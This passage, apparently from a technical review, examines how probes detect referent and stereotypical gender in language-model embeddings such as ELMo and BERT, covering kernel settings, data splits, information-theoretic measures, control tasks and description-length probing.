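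The alternative is to divide by the variance as well. scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.NuSVC*, the reference page for the same classifier in version 0.20 of the Python library, lists the simpler rule as the default and announces a switch to the variance-based rule in version 0.22. Both versions use LIBSVM for the calculation. Typical similarities between two unrelated vectors would be as follows:

| Variance per coordinate | Similarity, γ = 1/1,024 | Similarity, γ also divided by the variance |
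|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

In the bottom row, the simpler rule makes almost all vectors look alike, and the probe becomes nearly linear. For small exponents, $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$ is about $1 - \gamma d^2$, and the squared distance expands to

$$\|x_i - x\|^2 = \|x_i\|^2 + \|x\|^2 - 2\, x_i \cdot x.$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every training vector, and the female and male weights have equal totals, so the term cancels out of the score. The score is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, which makes the classifier linear. Zhao and colleagues' nonlinear probe may therefore have had an almost flat boundary, depending on the variance of ELMo's coordinates and the value of $\gamma$.

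If $\gamma$ is very large, each training vector is similar only to itself, so its similarity to any new vector is close to zero. The score is then approximately $b$, so the probe assigns nearly every new vector the same gender. Accuracy is close to 100% for that gender and 0% for the other, even if the vectors separate the genders perfectly.

Scaling also matters because the kernel adds up squared differences over all coordinates, so coordinates with a wide spread dominate. If male and female contexts differ by 1 in one coordinate and unrelated sentences differ by 10 in another, the second contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance. The scikit-learn documentation therefore strongly recommends rescaling each coordinate, for example to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and applying the same rescaling to the test vectors. Zhao and colleagues do not mention rescaling. It could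 help if coordinates with a small spread encode gender, but it could also amplify coordinates that contain only noise.

### A thousand coordinates and a thousand examples

With 1,024 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate any 1,025 points in general position, however they are labelled. With 1,078 points, it can still fit all but a negligible fraction of the possible labellings. Even a linear probe could therefore fit almost any random assignment of "male" and "female" to the training vectors.

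With so many coordinates, a probe can pick up accidental differences between the training examples, which then cause errors on new ones. This is more likely to have lowered the accuracies of 95.1% and 80.6% than to have inflated them, because they were measured on sentences outside the training set. The 1,078 training examples also contain less information than their number suggests, as they come from only 539 sentences. Part of the lower accuracy on female contexts could therefore be due to a shortage of training data rather than of gender information in the vectors. Training the probe on 100, 200 and then 500 sentences would help to test this. If the accuracy gap shrank steadily as the training set grew, it would be wrong to treat its size at 539 sentences as a property of ELMo.

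### Choosing ν on the evaluation sentences

If Zhao and colleagues tuned ν on the evaluation sentences, they probably overestimated the classifier's accuracy only slightly. An accuracy of 88% on 124 examples has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If ten settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 4.5 points on average. But neighbouring values of ν give similar classifiers that make many of the same mistakes, so the excess would be smaller.

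The accuracy gap is more vulnerable to this choice. Overall accuracy is the same whether the probe labels 59 male and 50 female contexts correctly, as in the reconstruction, or 54 and 55. The first result is a gap of 14.5 points in favour of men, and the second is a gap of 1.6 points in favour of women. Since ν affects the offset, two values of ν could give nearly the same overall accuracy but quite different gaps. Selecting ν by overall accuracy would then determine the gap more or less by chance. Reporting both per-class accuracies for all ten values would have shown whether the gap depends on ν.

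The usual way to avoid tuning on evaluation data is cross-validation. The researcher divides the training data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The researcher uses the evaluation sentences only after choosing ν.

### Splitting by sentence or by word

Zhao and colleagues divided the data by occurrence, so an occupation like "president" could appear in both the training and the evaluation sentences. Because of the gender swapping, memorising a gender for "president" does not help the probe, but it can still learn how "he" and "she" affect the vector of that word. An RBF probe is well suited to this, because the training vectors nearest to an evaluation vector for "president" are likely to include other occurrences of the word. The published accuracies therefore do not show whether the probe would work for an occupation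 absent from its training data.

Splitting the data by word would test this, because no occupation would appear in both the training and evaluation data. Basta and colleagues had to split by word because each of their words had one fixed label, which a probe could have memorised. If a probe for referent gender were much less accurate on new occupations than on those seen in training, it would mean either that ELMo has no common pattern for gender across words or that the probe failed to find one in 539 sentences.

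A sentence and its gender-swapped copy must stay on the same side of either split. Suppose "the engineer went back to her home" is in the test set and the version with "his" is in the training set. The two vectors for "engineer" share everything that depends on the rest of the sentence, so the training vector nearest to the test example may well be the one from the "his" version, which has the opposite label.

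An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. The squared distance is 1 between twins, 10 between unrelated contexts of the same gender, and 11 between unrelated contexts of opposite genders. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal weights, the twin contributes 0.37 towards the wrong answer, while each unrelated pair of twins in the training data contributes about 0.00003 towards the right one. Outweighing the twin would take nearly 13,000 such pairs. With fewer, the probe would mislabel the test example even though every vector marks gender in the same way. A smaller $\gamma$ weakens the effect.

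Separating twins can also cause errors when a probe learns stereotypes. If most of the "nurse" sentences in the training data have "she" and their twins with "he" are in the test data, a probe that learns to associate nurses with women will do worse than chance on nurses. Zhao and colleagues' main split keeps twins together, but cross-validation on the training data must do the same. A routine that assigns examples to the five parts at random would separate most twins and select the value of ν that does best on a distorted test.

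## What accuracy above chance shows about a vector

Whatever settings Zhao and colleagues chose for their classifier, it labelled far more than half of the held-out contexts correctly. They took this as evidence that ELMo's vectors for occupation words contain referent gender. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The probe beats chance on sentences outside its training data.
2. It could not do so unless the vectors differed systematically with gender.
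3. The vectors therefore encode gender.

The first premise is secure, even with only 62 sentence pairs. If the vectors gave the probe no information about gender, it would be as likely to get both versions of a sentence wrong as both right. In the reconstructed counts, it got both right in 47 to 50 pairs and both wrong in at most three. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance is less than one in 100 billion, and picking the best of ten settings could raise that at most tenfold.

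The second premise is true in a weak sense, since the probe can only label the two versions of a sentence differently if their vectors differ. But swapping may change more than gender. Most of the original sentences were probably about men, perhaps 55 of the 62. In that case, a probe that could only distinguish originals from swapped copies, and labeled originals "male" and copies "female", would be right for 55 men and 55 women, or 110 of the 124 contexts. The real probe was right for 109. This is probably not the main explanation, because such a probe would mislabel seven contexts of each gender rather than three and twelve, and it is unlikely that every copy could be identified from a single word's vector. Scoring the real probe separately on unaltered sentences about women would help to rule it out.

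The conclusion depends on what "encode" means, and researchers have proposed several definitions since 2019.

### One bit, whatever the score

The most literal definition comes from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which a vector reduces uncertainty about a property. For referent gender $Z$ and a vector $R$, it is

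$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about gender before one sees the vector. It is one bit if men and women are equally common. $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after one sees the vector.

Nobody can calculate $H(Z \mid R)$ exactly, because that would require the true probability of each gender for every possible vector. But a probe that outputs probabilities provides a bound. If it gives the correct gender a probability of $q$, its surprise is $-\log_2 q$ bits. On average, this is never less than $H(Z \mid R)$, so

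$$I(Z;R) \;\geq\; H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z \mid R)\right].$$

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. The probe's predicted labels also give a lower bound, even without probabilities. In the reconstructed table for ELMo, the predicted labels "male" and "female" carry about 0.49 bits of information about the true gender.

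There is also an upper bound. The data-processing inequality states that for any function $f$ of a sentence $S$,

$$I(Z; f(S)) \leq I(Z; S).$$

ELMo's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about gender than the sentence does. Anyone who has the sentence $S$ can compute the vector $f(S)$ and predict whatever can be predicted from it.

The vectors also cannot contain less information than the sentence if every vector is unique, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vector, and the inequality would apply in both directions. Pimentel and colleagues consider uniqueness a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even randomly drawn vectors would almost certainly never coincide. Their theorem is about all the vectors of a sentence together, but they note that the same reasoning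 applies to recovering a sentence from a single word's vector.

If "her" is in the sentence and settles the referent's gender, both the sentence and the vector for "engineer" contain the full bit of information about gender. The gap between 0.49 bits and one bit is then due to the probe and its training data. The vector would still contain the full bit if the probe had scored 60%.

The assumption fails in some cases. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, two sentences that differ only after "engineer" give that word the same vector. Rounding, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside, could also make different vectors identical. In principle, a rounded vector still has enough bits to distinguish sentences. At 32 bits per number, a word's vector from one layer of ELMo takes up 32,768 bits, while a sentence of 30 words from a vocabulary of a million needs only about 600. But a distant pronoun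 could still change the vector by less than the rounding error.

This definition is too weak, because nearly everything satisfies it. An ELMo with random weights would satisfy it by giving each sentence its own vectors, and so would a procedure that assigns every sentence a serial number. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that we would learn only about language from perfect probes, and that researchers should instead try to define how easy a property is to extract.

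### Information that a probe can use

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead conclude from the same theorem that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. They compare a document with an encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but finding the topic from the encrypted copy without the key would take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a language model may be useful because it makes gender easier to find, even though it adds no information.

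Their alternative is usable information, which they adapt from a 2020 theory. One first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes, such as all linear ones, and then replaces the true uncertainty with the average surprise of the best probe in that family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z \mid R)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R).$$

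In the earlier four-point example, where gender is the product of two coordinates, the usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for a family that includes the right curved boundary. Processing can increase usable information. If a later layer multiplied the two coordinates, the usable information for linear probes would rise to one bit.

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to measure what context adds to a word. They train one probe on the word's static vector and another on the static and contextual vectors combined, then subtract the first result from the second. Suppose a contextual vector contained only the second coordinate of the example, which indicates whether the pronoun matches the stereotype. On its own, this coordinate would not help predict gender, but together with the identity of the word it would determine gender completely. The usual comparison tests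 each vector separately, so it would show no contribution from context.

Usable information assumes that one can find the best probe in the family, which 539 training sentences may not allow. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, include the amount of data in the definition. For a learner that has seen a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples, they define

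$$I_\theta(R \to Z \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Z \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Z \mid R, d_N).$$

The first term is the learner's average surprisal on new examples without the vector, and the second is the same average with the vector. For their probes, the difference is zero before any training. Under certain conditions, it approaches the usable information as the training data grow, or the full mutual information if the learner's model can represent the true relationship. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a language model can increase it.

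It can also be negative. Suppose a probe is right for 80% of contexts but always 99% sure of its answer. Its average surprise is

$$0.8 \times 0.014 + 0.2 \times 6.64 = 1.34 \text{ bits},$$

which is worse than the one bit of someone who ignores the vector and gives each gender a probability of 50%. This probe beats chance by 30 percentage points and still has an information value of −0.34 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in practice. When they had few English examples of grammatical relations between words, vectors from BERT and similar models made their probes worse than using no vectors at all, while simpler static vectors helped. They blame overfitting, which is easier with high-dimensional vectors. Zhao and colleagues published only accuracies, so their results don't show how confident the probe was when it was wrong.

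### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well because it memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes do this on ELMo. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, which the word kept in every sentence. A probe can only learn this by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels:

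| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large network learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes exploit this.

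Pimentel and colleagues object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, because the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table. They argue that memorisation is part of knowing a language.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Their neural-network probe learned random tags with 69.6% accuracy from GPT-2's vectors, but with only 45.7% from those of a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Since the probe was the same, the vectors must have contributed to the score. They also tested prompting, which uses no separate probe and instead trains a prefix to the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods they compared, which would mean that it relied most on its own learning. The random copy suggests that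 it relied on this least, because prompting reached only 13.1% there on the real tags, against 12.6% for always giving the most common tag and 47.9% for the neural-network probe.

Applied to occupation words, the original procedure would assign each occupation a fixed random gender, so that every engineer might count as "female" and every president as "male". This control would suit Zhao and colleagues' experiment poorly, because their gender swapping already limits a probe that memorises occupations to 50% on the real task. Even a perfect score on the control would therefore not explain the 87.9% accuracy.

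A better control would keep the context relevant and randomise its meaning. Code referent gender $g$ as +1 for female and −1 for male, draw a random sign $c(o)$ for each occupation $o$, and use the label

$$z_{\text{control}} = c(o) \times g.$$

If "engineer" has a sign of +1 and "nurse" has a sign of −1, the label for "she" is "female" with "engineer" and "male" with "nurse". Both labels remain equally common, and the probe needs both the pronoun and the occupation to predict them. It cannot learn the sign of an occupation that is absent from the training data. If 10 of the 62 test pairs contained such occupations, the probe would have to guess on those and would get 5 right on average, so its best expected score would be 57 out of 62, or 92%.

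Suppose a probe scored 88% on the real gender labels, but only 55% when trained and tested on labels with male and female swapped for a random set of occupations. It would probably be relying on a pattern for gender that the occupations share. Scores of 88% and 85% would mean that it could also learn a separate rule for each occupation, and its accuracy on the real labels would not show which it had done. The result would depend on which occupations were swapped, especially if a few were very common, so one would have to repeat the test with several random sets.

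### Untrained networks and the cost of a label

Probing a network with random weights shows how much of a probe's success comes from the network's structure rather than its training. Even in an untrained right-to-left network, the vector for "engineer" depends partly on a later "her", because each state is computed from the previous one. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained input layer. A linear probe on its vectors predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer. Without such a baseline, Zhao and colleagues' result cannot show that ELMo learned to carry gender from one word to another.

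In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) argue that accuracy is too blunt for such comparisons, and that one should also count the effort needed to reach it. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The two agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$. The sender transmits the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels, the total is the online code length

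$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(z_m \mid r_m)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, and $q_j(z_m \mid r_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label $z_m$ of the vector $r_m$.

Suppose there are 16 contexts in blocks of 4, 4 and 8, and two models whose vectors differ in how clearly they mark gender. The numbers are invented:

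| Block | Probability of correct label, model A | Bits, model A | Probability of correct label, model B | Bits, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Next 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Last 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 5.88 | | 8.59 |

The probes end up equally good, but the one for model A needs fewer examples to reach that level. Without compression, the labels would take 16 bits. The compression is 16 / 5.88 = 2.7 for model A and 16 / 8.59 = 1.9 for model B.

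Voita and Titov compared probes trained on part-of-speech tags with probes trained on a control task that used random tags. On ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). However, the real tags did better on code length, needing 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random tags. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

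They also compared a randomised ELMo with one trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which was also used to train Zhao and colleagues' model. The task most similar to Zhao and colleagues' was deciding whether two expressions corefer. Accuracy was 92.9% for the trained model's first layer and 90.7% for the random version. The code for the random version was 65,000 bits, 27% longer than the trained model's 51,000. It was also longer than the 60,000 bits for the input layer alone, so random mixing of context made the labels harder to learn.

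A drawback of description length, as Pimentel and Cotterell point out, is that it grows without limit as the dataset grows, while their own measure settles at a fixed value. Researchers can therefore compare code lengths only for the same data. With Zhao and colleagues' sentences, a researcher would also have to keep each sentence and its swapped twin in the same block, since a twin in an earlier block could mislead the probe.

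### Gender in 396,347 biographies

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied description-length probing to gender on a much larger scale, using 396,347 English biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They probed every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Jina Embeddings (a model for document search), and compared most of these models in detail with copies that had random weights.

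They define compression as the online code length divided by the uncompressed length, but their values, such as 23.08, only make sense if the uncompressed length is divided by the online code length, as in Voita and Titov's work. A compression of 23.08 then means that each gender label takes about 0.04 bits to encode instead of one.

BERT-base showed no compression of gender in its first layers, while BERT-large showed a lot from the first layer on. After that, the pattern was similar in all models. Compression fell until a layer near the end, where the random copy did notably better than the trained model, and then rose to its highest value in the last layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the models first abstract away from gender and later reintroduce it. But their account of the early layers is inconsistent, because they write in one passage that gender information is concentrated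 in the first and last layers and in another that the lower layers contain relatively little.

Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so by the data-processing inequality, the last layer as a whole cannot contain information about gender that a middle layer lacked. Information that the last layer seems to "reintroduce" must already have been in the middle layer, in a form that was harder for the probe to extract or at positions in the text that the probe did not cover.

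They also tested four methods for reducing gender bias. One, counterfactual data augmentation, retrains the model on text with altered gendered words. Another, dropout, switches off random parts of the network more often during training. The other two add small trained modules to the model or project gender-related components out of its vectors. Researchers can use augmentation and dropout either in the original training or afterwards. The following figures are for the last layer, and the bits per label follow from them:

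| Model | Treatment | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | Augmentation in original training | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large | Augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base | None | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base | Dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

Only augmentation during the original training made a large difference, and even that left gender very easy to extract. Adding dropout to BERT-base afterwards improved its scores on all three tests of bias in the model's output, but made gender slightly easier to extract from its vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also conclude that larger models store more gender information, but in the last layer the untreated BERT-base had slightly higher compression than BERT-large.

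Finally, they trained three of the models further to predict occupation from the biography. This greatly reduced the compression of gender, especially in the last layers, and often brought it below the level of the random copies. Training a model to sort people into 28 occupations apparently rearranges its vectors so that gender is harder to find.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a model as biased at a given layer if gender is significantly more compressible there than in the random copy. This definition is questionable because a biography that calls its subject "she" states the person's gender, and encoding that information is part of representing the text correctly. The study also provides little evidence about whether gender propagates to words such as "engineer" or "nurse", because a vector for a whole biography can reflect the word "she" directly.

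### Decodable, and by how much

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reflects the current view. They consider probes suitable for establishing that information is present, but showing that a model relies on it requires experiments that alter the vectors. They also distinguish between a property that a vector encodes and one that can merely be computed from it, and warn that a complex probe's success may show only that the property can be computed. They recommend control tasks, the simplest probe that works, and repeated runs with different data splits. By these standards, Zhao and colleagues showed that one kind of nonlinear probe can extract gender from ELMo's vectors after training on 539 sentence pairs.

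Su and Zhang (2026) formalize the distinction in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. A vector encodes a property if their mutual information exceeds some threshold. A family of probes decodes the property if at least one member has an expected error below some tolerance. They prove that encoding does not imply decodability with the example of a model that stores only $M^2$, where $M$ is a number drawn from a normal distribution. $M^2$ gives the magnitude of $M$ but not its sign, so no probe can recover $M$ accurately. Referent gender is a simpler case. If the vector contains the full bit, some function recovers gender perfectly, and decodability depends only on whether the chosen family includes that function.

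Their framework also covers probes that fail. Their own study of drone videos had a sample too small to reliably detect correlations below about 0.6, so the observed correlation of 0.08 did not show that the information was absent. By a similar calculation, a probe tested on 124 independent contexts needs a true accuracy of about 61% to have an 80% chance of showing an effect at the 5% significance level. Zhao and colleagues' probe scored well above this, but a failure on a test set of that size would not have ruled out a weaker signal.

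Accuracy also doesn't measure how much of a vector is about gender. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual procedure and predicts the vector from a list of known features. It then removes one feature at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the speech sound from the list of features harmed the prediction more than removing the speaker did.

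A probe could identify gender accurately from ELMo vectors even if gender accounted for little of their variation. Suppose all 1,024 coordinates vary equally, and one of them is +1 in every female context and −1 in every male one. A linear probe could then identify gender perfectly from that coordinate, which accounts for only 0.1% of the variation.

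## Gender taken from the context and gender attached to the word

A probe that labels an occurrence of "nurse" as female may depend on referent gender, indicated by a "she" elsewhere in the sentence, or on stereotypical gender, the association language models tend to make between the word "nurse" and women. ELMo's vectors probably contain both, and the two components that Zhao and colleagues found seem to correspond to them. Only referent gender has to come from another word, so a probe's success is evidence of propagation between words only if the stereotype can't explain it.

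### A probe that knows only the stereotype

Consider a probe that answers "female" for every nurse and "male" for every engineer. Here are 200 sentences of the kind one might find in ordinary text (the numbers are invented):

| | "she" | "he" | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 45 | 5 | female |
| engineer | 15 | 135 | male |

The probe is right for 45 of the nurse sentences and 135 of the engineer sentences, or 90% of the total. It labels 96% of the male contexts correctly and 75% of the female ones. Vectors that contain no information from the pronoun can therefore produce both high accuracy and a gap of 21 percentage points.

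If a gender-swapped copy of every sentence is added, there are 50 nurses and 150 engineers with each pronoun, and the probe is right for 200 of the 400 sentences. As with GloVe vectors, it gets 50% whatever the mix of occupations, because it gives both versions of a sentence the same answer. A probe that relied on any other clue that swapping doesn't change, such as the sentence's topic or verbs, would also get 50%. Since Zhao and colleagues tested their probe on swapped pairs, stereotypes can't account for its overall accuracy of about 88%.

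The limit does not hold for each gender separately. In the example, the probe is right for 75% of the male contexts and 25% of the female ones after swapping, because engineers outnumber nurses. Swapping balances only the probe's data. ELMo learned its vectors from text in which the stereotypes mostly held, so its vector for a female engineer may still lean male, which may cause a probe to mislabel her.

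### Stereotyped words in ELMo

Basta and colleagues measured the gender association of the word itself. They computed ELMo vectors for Gonen and Goldberg's 5,000 words in randomly chosen sentences from news text. Half of the words are biased towards "she" in static vectors ("bridal", "diet") and half towards "he" ("hero", "cigar"). An RBF support vector machine trained on 1,000 of the words classified the other 4,000 with an average accuracy of 85.56%.

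In Basta and colleagues' test, "cigar" counts as male even in "she lit a cigar". Each word has the same label in every sentence, so a probe needs no information from the context. This makes the experiment nearly the reverse of Zhao and colleagues', although the model, type of classifier and accuracy are similar. A probe that used only the word could in principle score 100% on Basta and colleagues' test, but it would score 50% on swapped pairs.

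Context may still have helped a little, because a sentence containing "bridal" is more likely than most to contain "she". For a different measurement, Basta and colleagues left out sentences that contained gendered words, but they don't mention doing so for the classifier. Repeating the test without such sentences would show how much of the 85.56% comes from the words alone.

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was more accurate on static vectors, even debiased ones, than on ELMo, and Basta and colleagues concluded that ELMo learns the bias at a lower rate. But each word's label comes from its position between "he" and "she" in the original static vectors. Those vectors therefore necessarily contain the information that determines the labels, while ELMo has to reproduce the associations of a different model.

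Their other measurements conflict on whether ELMo is less stereotyped than static vectors. When they sorted 1,000 strongly gendered words into two clusters, ELMo's clusters matched the gender labels for 70.1% of the words, against 99.9% for static vectors. For occupations, they correlated the share of each word's nearest neighbours that were stereotypically male or female with the occupation's original bias. The correlation was 0.89 in ELMo and 0.774 in static vectors, so ELMo is more stereotyped by this measure.

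### The gender of "The"

Another way to exclude a word's own gender association is to probe a word that has none. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, did this with "The". They studied translation systems in which an encoder computes contextual embeddings for the English words and a decoder translates from them. Gender matters here because "the doctor" has to become "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin" in German.

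The sentences came from WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 sentences. In one, a developer argues with a designer because "she", meaning the developer, disliked the design. The set has 1,826 sentences that refer to a man, 1,822 that refer to a woman and 240 that refer to a person of unspecified gender. The pronoun matches the stereotype of the occupation in 1,584 sentences and contradicts it in another 1,584.

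Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues trained an RBF support vector machine for each translation system on the vectors from 1,000 random sentences and tested it on the remaining 2,888. They did this ten times with the vectors of the occupation words and ten times with those of "The". *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, a 2022 version of the study, specifies that this "The" directly precedes the occupation and that the classifier chose between male, female and neutral. Always answering "male" would be right 47% of the time.

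"The" is equally common with men and women, so they argue that any gender in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence. This is correct, but the rest of the sentence includes the occupation. In "The developer", the vector for "The" could reflect the male stereotype of "developer" without any influence from "she". Only the balance of WinoMT, which works in the same way as swapping, prevents a probe from gaining accuracy from this stereotype. Using "The" therefore rules out gender associations of the probed word itself, while balanced sentences keep a probe from benefiting from those of nearby words.

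Many WinoMT sentences have a twin that differs only in the pronoun. Because the split was random, about a quarter of the test sentences would have had their twin in the training data. This can mislead an RBF probe, as the earlier example of separated twins showed, so the scores may underestimate the accessible gender information in the vectors.

### Three kinds of translation system

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared three designs. A bilingual system handles one pair of languages. A shared system has a single encoder and decoder for all languages. A language-specific system has a separate encoder and decoder for each language and combines them as needed. The researchers trained all three on the same text, mainly from the European Parliament, with about two million sentences per language pair. They also trained versions of the two multilingual systems with Russian added.

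Probes detected more gender information in the language-specific encoder than in the shared one, both in "The" and in the occupation words. In the 2022 version, Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters across languages makes a system discard features that matter for only some of those languages. Among the bilingual systems, the probe did best on the English–German encoder, by 30%. The English side of the training text was similar for German, Spanish and French, so the target language apparently affects how much gender information an English vector contains.

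The systems that encoded more gender also tended to translate it better. This table gives the percentage of WinoMT sentences in which the translated occupation had the correct gender:

| Target language | Bilingual | Shared | Shared, with Russian | Language-specific | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.1 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| Spanish | 46.0 | 51.7 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
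| French | 42.2 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 |

The language-specific system beat the shared one in every comparison here, though for French without Russian the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Several scores are no better than a system would get by always choosing the same gender. For translation into Russian, all systems scored between 32% and 36%.

The gender encoded in the vectors can't fully explain these differences. The language-specific system has one English encoder, so its German, Spanish and French decoders all receive the same vectors. Yet with Russian included, it was right for 65.5% of the German translations and 49.1% of the French ones. Adding Russian also changed the probes' results by only +1% to −3%. But the accuracy of German translations rose by 9 percentage points in the language-specific system, and that of Spanish translations fell by 7 in the shared system.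 Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's attention. When Russian was added, the decoders drew more on the vector for "The", which helps only if that vector encodes gender, and in the shared system it encoded little.

They also report that all 23 occupations the systems most often mistranslated appear in the probes' lists of common errors, and infer that encoded gender affects the translations. This is weak evidence, because the lists for the different systems together include 38 of the 40 occupations on Zhao and colleagues' 2018 list. Nearly any set of mistranslated occupations would have overlapped with them.

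Costa-jussà and Basta worked on both this study and the one on stereotyped words, but the two studies evaluate encoded gender in opposite ways. In the 2019 study, a successful probe meant that ELMo was biased. In the translation study, it means that the encoder has the information needed to choose between "der" and "die". Both evaluations are reasonable because the labels differ. An encoder that marks "cigar" as male has learned a stereotype, but one that marks a particular developer as female because of "she" has represented the sentence correctly. By this standard, the gender that Zhao and colleagues' probe found in ELMo is desirable in itself, and any bias would be in how unevenly ELMo represents it.

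The result for "The" also raises the question of how selectively gender information spreads between words. In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022) studied translation from French into English and found gender information in the vectors of all words, in both the encoder and the decoder. If "she" affects every word's vector, finding gender information in the vector for "developer" does not show that the model has linked "she" to the developer. WinoMT could be used to test this directly because each of its sentences mentions two people. In the example above, "she" is the developer, but one could train a probe to predict the pronoun's gender from the vector for "designer". If this probe were as accurate as one trained on "developer", the vectors would indicate only that the sentence mentions a woman.

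### Two signals in masked sentences

Both kinds of gender can be present in the same vector. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to remove the stereotype and leave the rest in two sizes of BERT and a related model, ELECTRA. They distinguish gender bias, which is stereotypical gender, from factual gender, which comes from a pronoun, a word such as "queen" or coreference. They hypothesized that models encode the two in different places.

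Their sentences have the form "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring", with one or both of the bracketed words hidden. To measure the stereotype of a noun $n$, they hid the pronoun and compared the model's predictions with and without the noun:

$$\mathrm{RGP}(n) = \log \frac{P(\text{he} \mid n)}{P(\text{she} \mid n)} - \log \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \varnothing)}{P(\text{she} \mid \varnothing)},$$

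where $\varnothing$ means that the noun is hidden too. A value of zero means that revealing the noun makes no difference. "Housekeeper" averaged −2.01 across the three models, which multiplies the odds of "she" by about 7.5 if the logarithm is natural. "Carpenter" averaged 0.87, which multiplies the odds of "he" by 2.4. Models don't always share the stereotypes that employment figures suggest. Most salespeople in Zhao and colleagues' labour statistics are men, but the word leaned female in both versions of BERT and male in ELECTRA.

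Limisiewicz and Mareček measured factual gender by showing the pronoun and hiding the noun. This serves the same purpose as probing "The", since a hidden noun has no stereotype of its own. They trained a probe that rotates the vectors and gives each new coordinate two weights, one for stereotypical and one for factual gender. Most weights end up close to zero, and each signal is in the coordinates where its weight does not.

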